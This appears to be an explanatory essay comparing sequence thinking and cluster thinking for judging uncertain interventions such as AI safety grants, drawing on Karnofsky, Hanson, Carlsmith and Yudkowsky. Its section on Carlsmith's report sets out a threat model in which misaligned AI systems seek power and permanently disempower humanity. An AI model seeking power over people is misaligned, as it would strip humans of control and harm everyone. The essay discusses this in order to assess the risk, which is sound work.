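# Cluster thinking and sequence thinking in judging AI interventions

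## What the two ways of thinking are, and what a sign error is

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking are two ways of choosing between actions whose effects are hard to predict. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the terms in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a post on GiveWell's blog about how the organization compared charities that do very different things. People who fund or plan work on artificial intelligence face a harder version of the same problem.

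Suppose a foundation is considering a grant for research that aims to keep advanced AI systems under human control. One argument for the grant is that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe that kills billions of people, the research might make that catastrophe slightly less likely, and even a slight reduction in so large a risk would do more good than anything else the foundation could fund. Nobody can find a flaw in this argument, but there are some weaker signals against the grant. The team has never run a project before, most of the specialists the foundation consulted doubt the method, and most past projects that promised as much achieved little. The foundation has to decide whether the size of the promised benefit is enough to justify the grant, or whether a few modest doubts can outweigh it.

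### Karnofsky's definitions

Karnofsky defines sequence thinking as making a decision using a single model of the world. The person deciding breaks the decision into key questions, takes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion the guesses imply. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival. Hanson set out ten propositions that the case depends on and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. The chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand if each has a probability of 50 per cent, and about one in nine if each has a probability of 80 per cent. From these estimates, Hanson concluded in favour of signing up.

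Cluster thinking means judging an action from several perspectives, which can be anything from a detailed model to a rough observation that the plan resembles others that went badly. A cluster thinker works out which choice each perspective supports and weighs those conclusions against one another, without trying to merge everything into one model. Cluster thinking is distinctive in limiting how far an uncertain perspective can move the decision, which Karnofsky calls sandboxing. If a shaky argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than a shaky argument for a factor of ten.

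The size of the stakes still matters under this rule. In the comments beneath the post, Karnofsky explained that the limit on an argument's weight rises with its certainty, so a moderately certain argument can matter a lot if the stakes are large, and a highly certain one can determine the whole decision. Cluster thinkers also tend to ask for stronger support when the recommended action is stranger. Karnofsky calls this "regression to normality" and regards it as a common but not necessary part of cluster thinking.

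### One choice, worked both ways

Both methods can use expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $50. Karnofsky's example applies expected value to two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that humans eventually colonize space.

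The sequence thinker begins with A. She estimates the lives saved per dollar from the cost of a vaccination and how much it lowers the risk of death. She cuts this estimate by 50 per cent because the charity may understate its costs and overstate its evidence, and by another 50 per cent for doubts about the organization's competence. For B, she multiplies the estimated increase in the probability of colonization by the value of colonization, counted in lives, and divides by the charity's budget. These inputs are mostly guesswork, so she discounts the result heavily: 95 per cent for the speculative calculation, 75 per cent for competence, 80 per cent because experts seem to favour A, and 95 per cent because charities like A have a better record.

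Karnofsky leaves the underlying quantities as letters, but his discounts reduce A to a quarter of its original estimate and B to one part in 8,000, which puts B at a 2,000-to-one disadvantage. A future in which people settle other planets could contain so many lives that B's original estimate is millions of times A's. If it is one million times A's, B's estimate is still 500 times A's after the discounts, and the sequence thinker funds the space research.

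The cluster thinker has the same facts. He gives the calculation for A a lot of weight because it shows a very low cost per life saved and is unlikely to be badly wrong. The calculation for B also looks good, but he gives it little weight. He counts B's lead after all the discounts as one point in its favour among several considerations. A looks like the better organization, experts favour it, and charities of its type have done better in the past. He is fairly confident in each of these signals, and together with A's calculation they lead him to fund the vaccines.

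Both thinkers calculated, but they combined what they knew in different ways. The sequence thinker accounts for expert opinion by multiplying by 0.2, so a large enough number elsewhere in the chain can outweigh it. The cluster thinker considers expert opinion separately, where no estimate of colonization's value can reduce its weight. The cluster thinker also reaches a decision without settling how probable colonization is or how good it would be.

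Real cases are less clear-cut. Karnofsky regards the Copenhagen Consensus, which ranks the world's problems by costs and benefits, as about as close to pure sequence thinking as one generally sees. Ben Todd commented on the post that a panel of economists sets the final ranking and often departs from the cost-benefit order, which looked to him like cluster thinking. Karnofsky granted that there are few if any pure examples. The two methods also reach the same conclusion when a calculation is reliable enough to outweigh every other perspective, as in some engineering problems.

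### Robustness, model error and priors

The vaccine estimate has what Karnofsky calls robustness, and the space estimate lacks it. He defines robustness, loosely by his own admission, as roughly the odds that a conclusion would stay the same given more information, more perspectives and better thinking. A precise estimate may not be robust, since a figure with six decimal places can rest on a guess.

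Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a technical companion to the post, compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a certain business, about which the investor knows very little, goes public. Her best guess at the probability is 60 per cent, which she lowers to 50 to be conservative. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but a week of research could easily change the second estimate and would not change the first. Karnofsky thinks the first estimate should carry more weight in a decision, whereas sequence thinking by default treats the two alike.

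One source of fragility is model error, the chance that a model has the wrong structure or omits a key factor. This is separate from the chance events within the model. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much model error can matter. Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The numbers are illustrative, but the allowance for a flaw may be too small. The paper cites an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if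 all journals got the same scrutiny as top journals.

A prior is what one would believe about an action's value before seeing the particular estimate. Karnofsky explained the idea using online ratings in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars has a higher score than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, but the second is the safer choice. BeerAdvocate handled this problem by treating every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66. Three perfect reviews then raise a beer to only about 3.97, while a hundred raise it to 4.88. The site's average is the prior, and a beer needs many reviews to move far from it. Charities have no such average to use. A deworming charity could be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or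 with charities in general, and nobody has the figures for any of those groups.

Much of a prior comes from outside views, which are judgments based on the record of similar cases or on expert opinion. An inside view is a judgment based on the causal details of the case itself. In the foundation's decision, the argument from catastrophe is an inside view, and the doubts about the grant are mostly outside views. A sequence thinker has no obvious way to combine the two except by ad hoc discounts, and the inside view often dominates. In cluster thinking, outside views usually outweigh an uncertain inside view.

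Karnofsky treats sequence and cluster thinking as workable approximations to an ideal way of reasoning, and he thinks cluster thinking is closer to it in some ways. His ideal reasoner would hold several models at once, estimate how much each model's answer might change if the model were improved, and combine the answers, giving less weight to the less reliable ones. The prior would be one of these models. He warns that his formal account of the ideal may itself be badly flawed.

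### Errors of size and errors of sign

If the space research in Karnofsky's example achieves nothing, the donor has wasted money that could have vaccinated children. She misjudged how much good the project would do, which is an error of size. A sign error is judging an action beneficial when it is harmful on balance, or the reverse. A funder who backs a harmful project because of this mistake would have done better not to spend the money, and a larger grant or a more capable team does more damage. In the reverse case, the funder turns down a good project or even campaigns against it.

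The usual discounts for uncertainty do not catch sign errors. The 2011 GiveWell post describes a common pattern of reasoning in which a donor estimates a charity's value per dollar and adds that, even with a 75 per cent chance of failure, a quarter of that value remains. This assumes that failure means achieving nothing. The discounts in the rotavirus example work the same way, because a positive number stays positive however many times it is multiplied by 5 per cent. To catch a sign error, somebody has to think of a way the project could do harm, or notice that similar projects have done harm.

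The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the difference with a hiker who is fine-tuning her course and working out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. The needle might point anywhere, so her careful adjustments are worthless. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but terrorists could use it to build weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. Somebody will develop it anyway, and it is better that responsible people do, which favors funding again. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only leave less time to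 prepare. Bostrom goes through several more reversals and sees no clear reason to think that the last one is final. Some crucial considerations concern only size, for instance by showing that another cause is far better, but those in the nanotechnology case keep changing whether funding looks helpful or harmful.

AI safety research can go wrong in the same way. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful, which attracts money and speeds up the development of more powerful models. If faster development is dangerous, the research could do more harm than good. Schmied (2026) notes in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that people once raised this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and now raise it about research into models' internal workings.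 Benchmarks are of limited help in detecting the problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a better safety score may reflect little more than a more capable model. This doesn't prove that the research does harm, but it makes it harder for a funder to tell whether the work she paid for made models safer or just more capable.

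In the October 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky, by then working at the AI company Anthropic, whether a project's chance of helping was more like 60/40 or 51/49. For people trying to improve the very long-run future, he answered "worse than 51/49", meaning barely better than even. He found 60/40 more reasonable for effects of smaller scope. These are guesses from a conversation, and he still called AI safety a great cause to work in.

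### Four positions

The foundation could build the best model it can and act on the result, however strange. It could weigh many perspectives and limit the influence of each uncertain one, as Karnofsky recommends for final decisions. It could keep the calculation but correct for its likely error by moving the estimate towards a prior, and moving it further the less reliable it is. Or it could divide its money among several worldviews without settling which is right. Each worldview is a set of moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favours a different kind of giving.

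## The case for following one explicit model

When the foundation writes out its argument for the AI grant step by step, critics can see which steps to dispute. If the argument depends on a method still working once models become much more capable, a specialist who doubts that can say so, and the foundation has to answer her or lower its estimate. A verdict reached by weighing ten impressions is harder to challenge. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, raised this problem in the comments on Karnofsky's GiveWell post. Someone who loses one of ten arguments can reply that nine remain, and few opponents have the patience to refute several at once. Helen Toner, another commenter, thought this kind of reasoning looked very similar to rationalization. Karnofsky replied that the two are often hard to tell apart and that he often mistakes one for the other.

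An explicit model also takes the size of a benefit into account. Beckstead imagined a donor who rates charities on the quality of their programme, their staff, their monitoring and their need for funds. A very well run opera charity could beat an average vaccination charity on most of these ratings, though few people would expect it to do as much good per dollar. Karnofsky thought his version of cluster thinking mostly avoids this result, because it gives well-supported claims more weight when the stakes are high. But he agreed that sequence thinking is a good antidote to scope insensitivity, the tendency to react to a problem in much the same way regardless of how many people it affects.

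The researcher Katja Grace argues in 80,000 Hours' *Estimation is the best we have* that the difficulty of measuring welfare is no reason for a donor who cares about welfare to choose by some other standard. She is answering a frequent objection to explicit models, that nobody can measure how much good an action does. A chief executive who cannot tell which decisions will raise the company's value would sound ridiculous if he promised shareholders punctual meetings instead. And if someone expects a rule of thumb to produce more welfare than an estimate, they have in effect found a better way to estimate welfare. 80,000 Hours' *Can you measure the good you'll do* similarly argues that anyone who picks one career over another, other than at random, has already judged it better.

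Grace's argument works well against people who refuse to estimate at all. It is weaker against cluster thinkers, who also estimate but disagree about how to combine the results. Grace allows that intuition might assess some risks better than explicit calculation, though she had seen no evidence for this. If it does, she would turn the intuitions into numbers and combine them with information from other sources, and a cluster thinker could accept most of that.

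Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, but he thinks sequence thinking is in shorter supply. In his experience, people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions and understand an unfamiliar subject poorly at first, but eventually understand it more deeply than others. People who rely on cluster thinking hold reasonable views from the start and improve less with study. He also admits he first dismissed several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some people's views on the worst global catastrophic risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic. Their proponents had researched them more thoroughly than he realized.

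Explicit reasoning can also lead to conclusions that expert opinion and convention would have ruled out. GiveWell was a bet on this kind of reasoning. Its founders expected to be wrong about many things, and its early figures for the cost of saving a life were too optimistic, but acting on the idea in public let other people test and improve it. Karnofsky thinks most new ideas are flawed, but that some are still worth backing because other people can improve them in this way.

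### Hanson's ten steps

Robin Hanson's case for cryonics is an example of such a chain, which fails if any step fails. His ten steps include civilization surviving and advancing, the cryonics organization keeping the body frozen, somebody being willing and allowed to pay for revival, and scanners recording the brain in enough detail for a computer to simulate it. According to Jeff Kaufman's spreadsheet *Cryonics Probabilities*, Hanson gave nine of the steps an 80 per cent chance each, and gave 50 per cent to the step that brain science will have workable models of the relevant cells. Multiplying the ten figures gives 6.7 per cent, or about 1 in 15.

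Hanson turned a probability into a decision by considering someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that. If this person discounts future years at 2 per cent from the moment of revival, a very long second life is worth $5 million. Hanson halved this because the person might only half identify with the simulated copy. A 5 per cent chance of revival is then worth $125,000, about the price of the most expensive cryonics arrangement at the time.

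Karnofsky objects that one bad estimate ruins the whole calculation. If one of the steps put at 80 per cent should have been 0.001 per cent, the chance of revival falls from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 1.2 million, which is worth roughly two dollars by Hanson's method.

Leaving out a step does the same damage, because it amounts to giving that step a probability of 100 per cent, and it is harder to notice. Hanson's list has no separate step for dying where the cryonics team can reach the body in time. Kaufman's does, but he put the chance of a sudden or otherwise unsuitable death at only 10 per cent in one version and 30 per cent in another, so omitting the step changes the result little. If the missing step had a probability of one in 100,000, the estimate would be 100,000 times too high, even though every number listed looked sensible. Karnofsky adds that such mistakes usually make an unusual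 plan look better than it is, since forgotten conditions and inflated probabilities both raise the estimated chance of success.

Defenders can reply that a written chain is at least easy to correct. One reader of Hanson's ten steps gave the step on brain-cell models a probability of 0.1 per cent, and gave freezing and scanning low probabilities too. The product of all ten was about 1 in 7 million. Anyone who compares these estimates with Hanson's can see that the dispute is mainly about neuroscience and scanning, and can look into those subjects.

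### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell. It starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals might try to gain power over people and keep it. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

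| Premise, in brief | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands how power would serve them | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power are much harder to make than versions that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
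| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and warned readers not to rely on it. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He had two doubts based on outside views: specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, but only hazily. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

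Other people can examine the premises one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's, including the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power. The chain can also help show that a grant meant to reduce risk would increase it. Suppose the foundation's grant would lower the third probability from 40 to 38 per cent, reducing the overall risk from 5.1 to 4.9 per cent. If the same research also makes AI more useful and raises the first probability from 65 to 70 per cent, the overall risk rises to 5.3 per cent. These changes are invented, and Carlsmith did not assess any interventions, but a funder who writes down both effects can see that whether the grant raises or lowers the risk depends on their relative size.

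Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and published estimates from twelve of them. The estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, a spread of nearly four million to one, and half were 2 per cent or less. Some disagreements are visible only in the figures for individual premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at a total of 2 per cent. Wallace thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95 per cent chance of enormous damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer's figures for the same two premises were 90 and 10 per cent. If both learned that the systems were certain to be feasible, Wallace's total would rise to about 17 per cent and the engineer's would barely change.

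In 2023, 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, answered the same questions. Their combined estimates were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises and much lower on the last three, and put the overall risk at 1 per cent. Carlsmith read their reasons and changed his mind only a little. Breaking the argument into premises made it easier to see where people disagreed but did not resolve their disagreement.

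### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks that arguments built like Carlsmith's tend to give probabilities that are far too low. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave each 50 per cent, and arrived at about 2 per cent. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent.

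Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened. Yudkowsky complains that people rarely manage to imagine this properly. Suppose a candidate either has a hidden strength that gives him a 90 per cent chance at every stage, or lacks it and has a 10 per cent chance, and an observer considers the two equally likely. Viewed alone, each stage seems to have a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 per cent. The correct answer is about 27 per cent, because a candidate with the strength passes all six stages more than half the time. After four successes, the observer should be nearly certain that he has the strength and should give him an 81 per cent chance of passing the last two.

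Carlsmith and Kaufman did both use conditional probabilities. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman explains that each guess in his list of some two dozen lines assumes everything above it has gone well. Yudkowsky called the list an "egregious" example, and Kaufman discussed the criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). But stating the condition is easier than imagining a world in which a dozen surprising things have already gone right. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that if the first few premises come true, they probably have a common cause, and the later ones should become much more likely. Carlsmith replied that such a cause should be a premise in a good argument, and that some of his premises seem largely unrelated, such as how soon AI arrives and how hard it is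 to align. He conceded that he might have underrated the link between a trillion dollars of damage and a complete loss of control.

A chain gives the probability that every listed step happens, so it can also leave out routes to the same outcome that skip some of the steps. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, for example, or build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls his figure a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares also expects some catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise, but most of the gap between their estimates comes from the probabilities they assign to the premises, and neither man attributes it mainly to the omitted routes.

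Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people avoid extreme numbers. Soares calculates that "reasonable uncertainty" of about 50 per cent per step gives a six-step argument a probability of about 1.5 per cent and a three-step argument 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to avoiding extremes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the prediction markets' figure for Trump required something like 80 per cent for one remaining stage and 90 per cent for the other, which would have sounded reckless from a lone forecaster. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of the fallacy and ridiculed him for giving only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Carlsmith's premise was narrower, that there would be strong incentives to build systems with all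 three of the properties he listed. If a reader considers his first two premises settled and sets both to 100 per cent, the rest of his figures give just under 10 per cent.

The cryonics spreadsheet offers a rough test, and its longer lists do tend to give lower chances of success. Breakdowns with five and eight lines give about 1 in 4 and 1 in 3, Hanson's ten steps give 1 in 15, a thirteen-step version gives between 1 in 7 and 1 in 435, and Kaufman's long list gives about 1 in 450 or worse. Yudkowsky's theory predicts this pattern, but so does Karnofsky's worry about missing steps, because a short list may have left out real obstacles. Carlsmith tested his own argument by cutting it from six premises to three, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and the product was still about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he was used to the six-premise version and was trying to keep his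 answers consistent.

Soares's better test is to build a chain for the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith fairly objected that humanity might survive without all three, and Soares makes the same objection about omitted routes to catastrophe. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that an author can also inflate a probability by listing many ways for something to happen. Ten independent routes at 10 per cent each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one occurs, but if the true figure for each is 1 per cent, the chance is under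 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether, which seems too strong. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. The errors Yudkowsky describes are still good reasons to check a product against a direct judgment of the conclusion. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44 per cent but put the overall risk at 65 per cent. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he attributed the difference partly to the multiple stage fallacy.

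### Extreme ratios and maximal cases

Comparing two chains of reasoning can produce the absurd result that one cause is millions or billions of times as good as another. Karnofsky treats such results as a warning about sequence thinking, but Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the GiveWell post, blamed uneven comparisons. People often work out the largest possible benefits of one option and only the ordinary benefits of the other. They might count effects on future generations for only one of the causes, or assume that one will work through politics, where money may go further, while the other pays for services directly.

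The comparison between vaccines and space research is flawed because the sequence thinker credits space research with all the lives in a distant future but credits vaccines only with the children they save. Those children will work, have families and affect their societies' future. If a dollar spent on vaccines has even one-hundredth of the effect on the distant future that a dollar of space research has, a ratio of a million to one shrinks to about a hundred to one. The 2,000-to-one discount against space research would then reverse the donor's decision. Shulman expected that the best causes would never be ten orders of magnitude apart if people made the maximal case for each.

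Karnofsky agreed that this would bring the estimates closer but doubted anyone could say how much. The donor now has to guess how saving a child changes the distant future, and reasonable guesses differ enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. He added that cluster thinking had made him sceptical of such ratios even before he considered these indirect effects. Shulman limited his claim to the size of the estimates, noting that of two causes with effects of similar size, one might do good and the other harm.

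## The case for weighing many perspectives and limiting each

A cluster thinker only needs to know which charity each perspective favours and how far to trust that perspective, without having to guess how vaccinating a child will change the distant future. Karnofsky thinks this takes less effort than sequence thinking and tolerates more mistakes. Someone weighing six perspectives can be wrong about two of them and still choose well, whereas a single model has to be roughly right in every part.

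### The procedure

The foundation considering the AI grant would start by listing the relevant perspectives and what each one recommends. Some will recommend nothing. A commenter on *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* points out that most people's models of the world give strong predictions about a few things and hardly any about the rest. On most questions, at most one model has much to contribute, so combining several is easier than it sounds.

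The foundation then judges how robust each perspective is. It gives each one the weight that its importance would justify, up to a limit that depends on its robustness. Karnofsky gives no scale for this, so the numbers below are invented.

| Perspective | Recommends | Importance if correct | Robustness | Limit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from catastrophe | Fund | 1,000,000 | Low | 2 | 2 |
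| Most specialists doubt the method | Decline | 4 | Moderate | 10 | 4 |
| Similar projects achieved little | Decline | 3 | Moderate | 10 | 3 |
| The team has never run a project | Decline | 2 | Moderate | 10 | 2 |

The foundation declines the grant by 9 points to 2. But under Karnofsky's rule, the limit on an argument rises with its certainty. If a year of research made the argument from catastrophe moderately robust, its limit would rise to 10, and the foundation would fund the project by 10 points to 9. If the argument became highly robust, it would have no limit and would decide the outcome.

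The result depends heavily on the limits. If the foundation had allowed even shaky arguments 10 points, it would have funded the project at the start. With cluster thinking, the dispute shifts from how large the stakes are to how robust the argument is, and Karnofsky defines robustness only loosely.

Beckstead tested the idea with a case in which avoiding some action would be weird, rude and against company policy, but somebody can imagine how the action would cause a nuclear meltdown. Beckstead wanted a method under which the possible meltdown could outweigh these trivial but certain reasons. Karnofsky's rule allows this, because it gives rudeness little weight, however certain, and gives a moderately plausible meltdown a lot. A pure guess about a meltdown might still be outweighed. Karnofsky defended this limit in general terms, arguing that if a sufficiently uncertain argument could decide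 the matter, cluster thinking would have the same problems as sequence thinking.

The rule also explains why Karnofsky may reply that he sees no problem with an argument but isn't placing much weight on it, which he knows is frustrating to hear. Showing him again that the argument has no visible flaw won't persuade him. He took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously after learning that people he respected agreed with it, that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox. Each of these facts gave him another reason to trust the conclusion, though none answered a specific objection.

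### Many weak arguments

Karnofsky did not claim that these ideas were original. He credited others, including Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee who had tried for years to find one strong argument for or against giving money to reduce the risk from AI. Sinick's view kept changing as new evidence came in. He noticed that some people had steadier and more accurate opinions on such questions, and concluded that they were relying on many weak arguments that supported the same conclusion.

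Sinick's example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a graduate's earnings. He gave six arguments for it, including the high pay of engineers, the intelligence that such a degree signals to employers, and conventional wisdom. Each has a decent counterargument. If each counterargument has an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all six succeed is about 1.5 per cent. Sinick knew his counterarguments overlapped, so he put his confidence in the claim at around 90 per cent.

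This approach is weakest when the perspectives are not independent of one another. Sinick later described an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, his colleagues are keen on the sector, and impressive people are joining it. All three may be effects of the same bubble. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on GiveWell's post, noted that adding a slight variation of a model one already has can shift the combined answer a lot while adding almost no information. Karnofsky agreed that the best solution was to keep track of how far the models depend on one another. In the grant decision, if all the specialists doubt the method because they read the same critical article, their doubts together give the foundation only one reason to decline.

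Luke Muehlhauser, whom Karnofsky also credits, recommends combining several outside views and then adjusting the result with inside knowledge. His *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) gives the example of a visitor to San Francisco who picks a Thai restaurant based on online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food. The visitor then eats a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour. None of the outside views account for this, but he understands the effect well enough to change his plans. Karnofsky replied that the fruit could count as one more perspective, one robust enough to outweigh the rest.

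Two other writers on Karnofsky's list applied similar ideas to sign errors and reached different conclusions. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, recalls telling a friend that safer seat belts must be good because their unknown effects cancel out. Later he started listing those effects. People who survive crashes go on to eat thousands of chickens and fish, which he counts as bad. Safer cars also encourage driving and therefore parking lots, which leave less room for wild animals that would have suffered, so seat belts look good again. But more driving warms the climate and may destabilize politics. Whether seat belts look good overall depends on which effects he has counted so far. Tomasik therefore favours actions that look good in a wide range of scenarios, such as promoting cooperation and careful reflection.

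In *Beware brittle arguments* (2013), Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, is less persuaded by such reversals. Economic growth might do harm by increasing meat consumption or accidents, but arguments of this kind usually depend on several uncertain claims, and they cover particular drawbacks but leave out the general benefits. He thinks they are too weak to overturn the view that growth is good. Tomasik also distrusts long chains of reasoning, but he leaves growth and technology off his list of safe bets because people with quite different values worry that faster technological progress does more harm than good.

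### The danger of rationalization

Beckstead shared Toner's worry that cluster thinking can hide rationalization, and he was at least as concerned about fooling himself as about being fooled by others. He suggested that cluster thinkers re-examine their other arguments whenever one of them is badly weakened.

Karnofsky accepts that cluster thinkers can rationalize. When he can't tell whether someone is doing so, he gives that person's view an intermediate weight until he knows more. He has also seen intelligent people defend a decision with a single weak reason, and suspects that some of them were drawing on dozens of observations they could not easily put into words. Sequence thinkers can rationalize too, since many of the numbers in a speculative model are guesses, which a determined person can often adjust to get the answer they want. But Karnofsky concedes that critics can catch this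 more easily when the chain of reasoning is written down, provided the author seeks them out.

Writing the arguments down also helps with cluster thinking. In *tlevin's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin (2023) describes using a spreadsheet to choose between a job at Open Philanthropy, law school and finishing a master's degree. Each row held one argument, with a score for each option. The argument that more schooling would delay full-time work scored 10 for the job, 0 for law school and 3 for the master's. The usefulness of legal knowledge in policy work scored 5 for law school and 0 for the others. tlevin didn't treat the totals as a verdict, but the list helped tlevin notice when a new adviser was only repeating an old argument, and it kept the most recent conversation from seeming the most important.

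A spreadsheet can't include arguments that nobody has mentioned. A person whose friends mostly favour one option will hear more reasons for it, and his totals will be skewed towards it. A foundation that consults only people who already work on AI safety has the same problem.

### Karnofsky's reasons for expecting better decisions

Karnofsky uses cluster thinking to defend cluster thinking, offering a collection of arguments that he admits overlap. Several of them concern the risk that the decision-maker has made a mistake without being able to see it.

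One missing or badly estimated step can ruin a chain of reasoning, as in Hanson's case for cryonics. *Some thoughts on deference and inside view models* gives an example from AI. Its author was first convinced that technical safety research was useful by a short argument: superintelligence would be a big deal, nobody knows what goal to give it, so it may be worth trying to find out. The author later saw that this relied on hidden assumptions. For instance, AI might gain power gradually, with much weaker systems coming first, or another upheaval such as nanotechnology might arrive before it. Karnofsky expects such omissions to make unusual plans look better than they are, but people also overlook ways a project could succeed, which makes it look worse than it is.

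Karnofsky gives the example of a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping from a height. He could discount the expected benefit by 90 per cent to allow for his condition, but he would be choosing the discount with the same impaired mind. A fixed limit on what any shaky argument can justify protects him better. The analogy is weaker for people who reason unusually well, but Karnofsky thinks people can easily overrate their own reasoning, especially if they judge others by what they say and not by whether they achieve their goals. The limit can still fail, because a drunk person can also overrate how robust his argument is.

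Karnofsky makes a related argument from financial markets, where an amateur should assume that his opinions about shares are worth nothing, however convincing they seem, because better-informed people have already traded on whatever he has noticed. Similarly, someone new to a subject should doubt that he has found a great opportunity that everyone else missed. Karnofsky presents this as a special case of the general rule about robustness, so it adds little to the argument about hidden mistakes. It also depends on many capable people looking for the same thing. Tomasik notes that people with unusual values should expect to find more overlooked opportunities, and the same would be true of people working on a problem that few others have studied.

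Karnofsky also worries about chains of reasoning that justify clear, immediate harm by a distant benefit, as some Marxists did. He doesn't rule out such reasoning, but he thinks the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be. Cluster thinking makes such harm harder to justify, because it counts the harm separately and doesn't let a large enough benefit simply outweigh it. But he admits that a preference for normal behaviour can also make people go along with terrible conventions.

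Karnofsky's argument about unforeseen effects is more independent, because it would apply even if every number in the model were correct. He expects most of the good that donations do to come from effects nobody has listed, which a model can't include. He believes outside views often predict these effects. He thinks acting honestly tends to have unexpected benefits and acting dishonestly unexpected harms, and that expert opinion is often a good guide to arguments one hasn't yet considered. He offers this as an impression from experience, without data.

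The outside view, which relies on similar past cases, may be least reliable for new technology. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Yudkowsky's view that outside views fail when the underlying causes change, because people end up arguing over which past cases are similar. Hanson replies that people invent new theories far too easily, and that an unfamiliar subject is the worst place to trust an untested one. The history of computer chips gives Yudkowsky some support. Processors had become faster for decades, through several changes of design, which suggested that the trend would continue. People who understood the physics expected power consumption and heat to stop it around 2005, and it broke down in 2004. But nobody understands the effects of advanced AI as well as those people understood chips.

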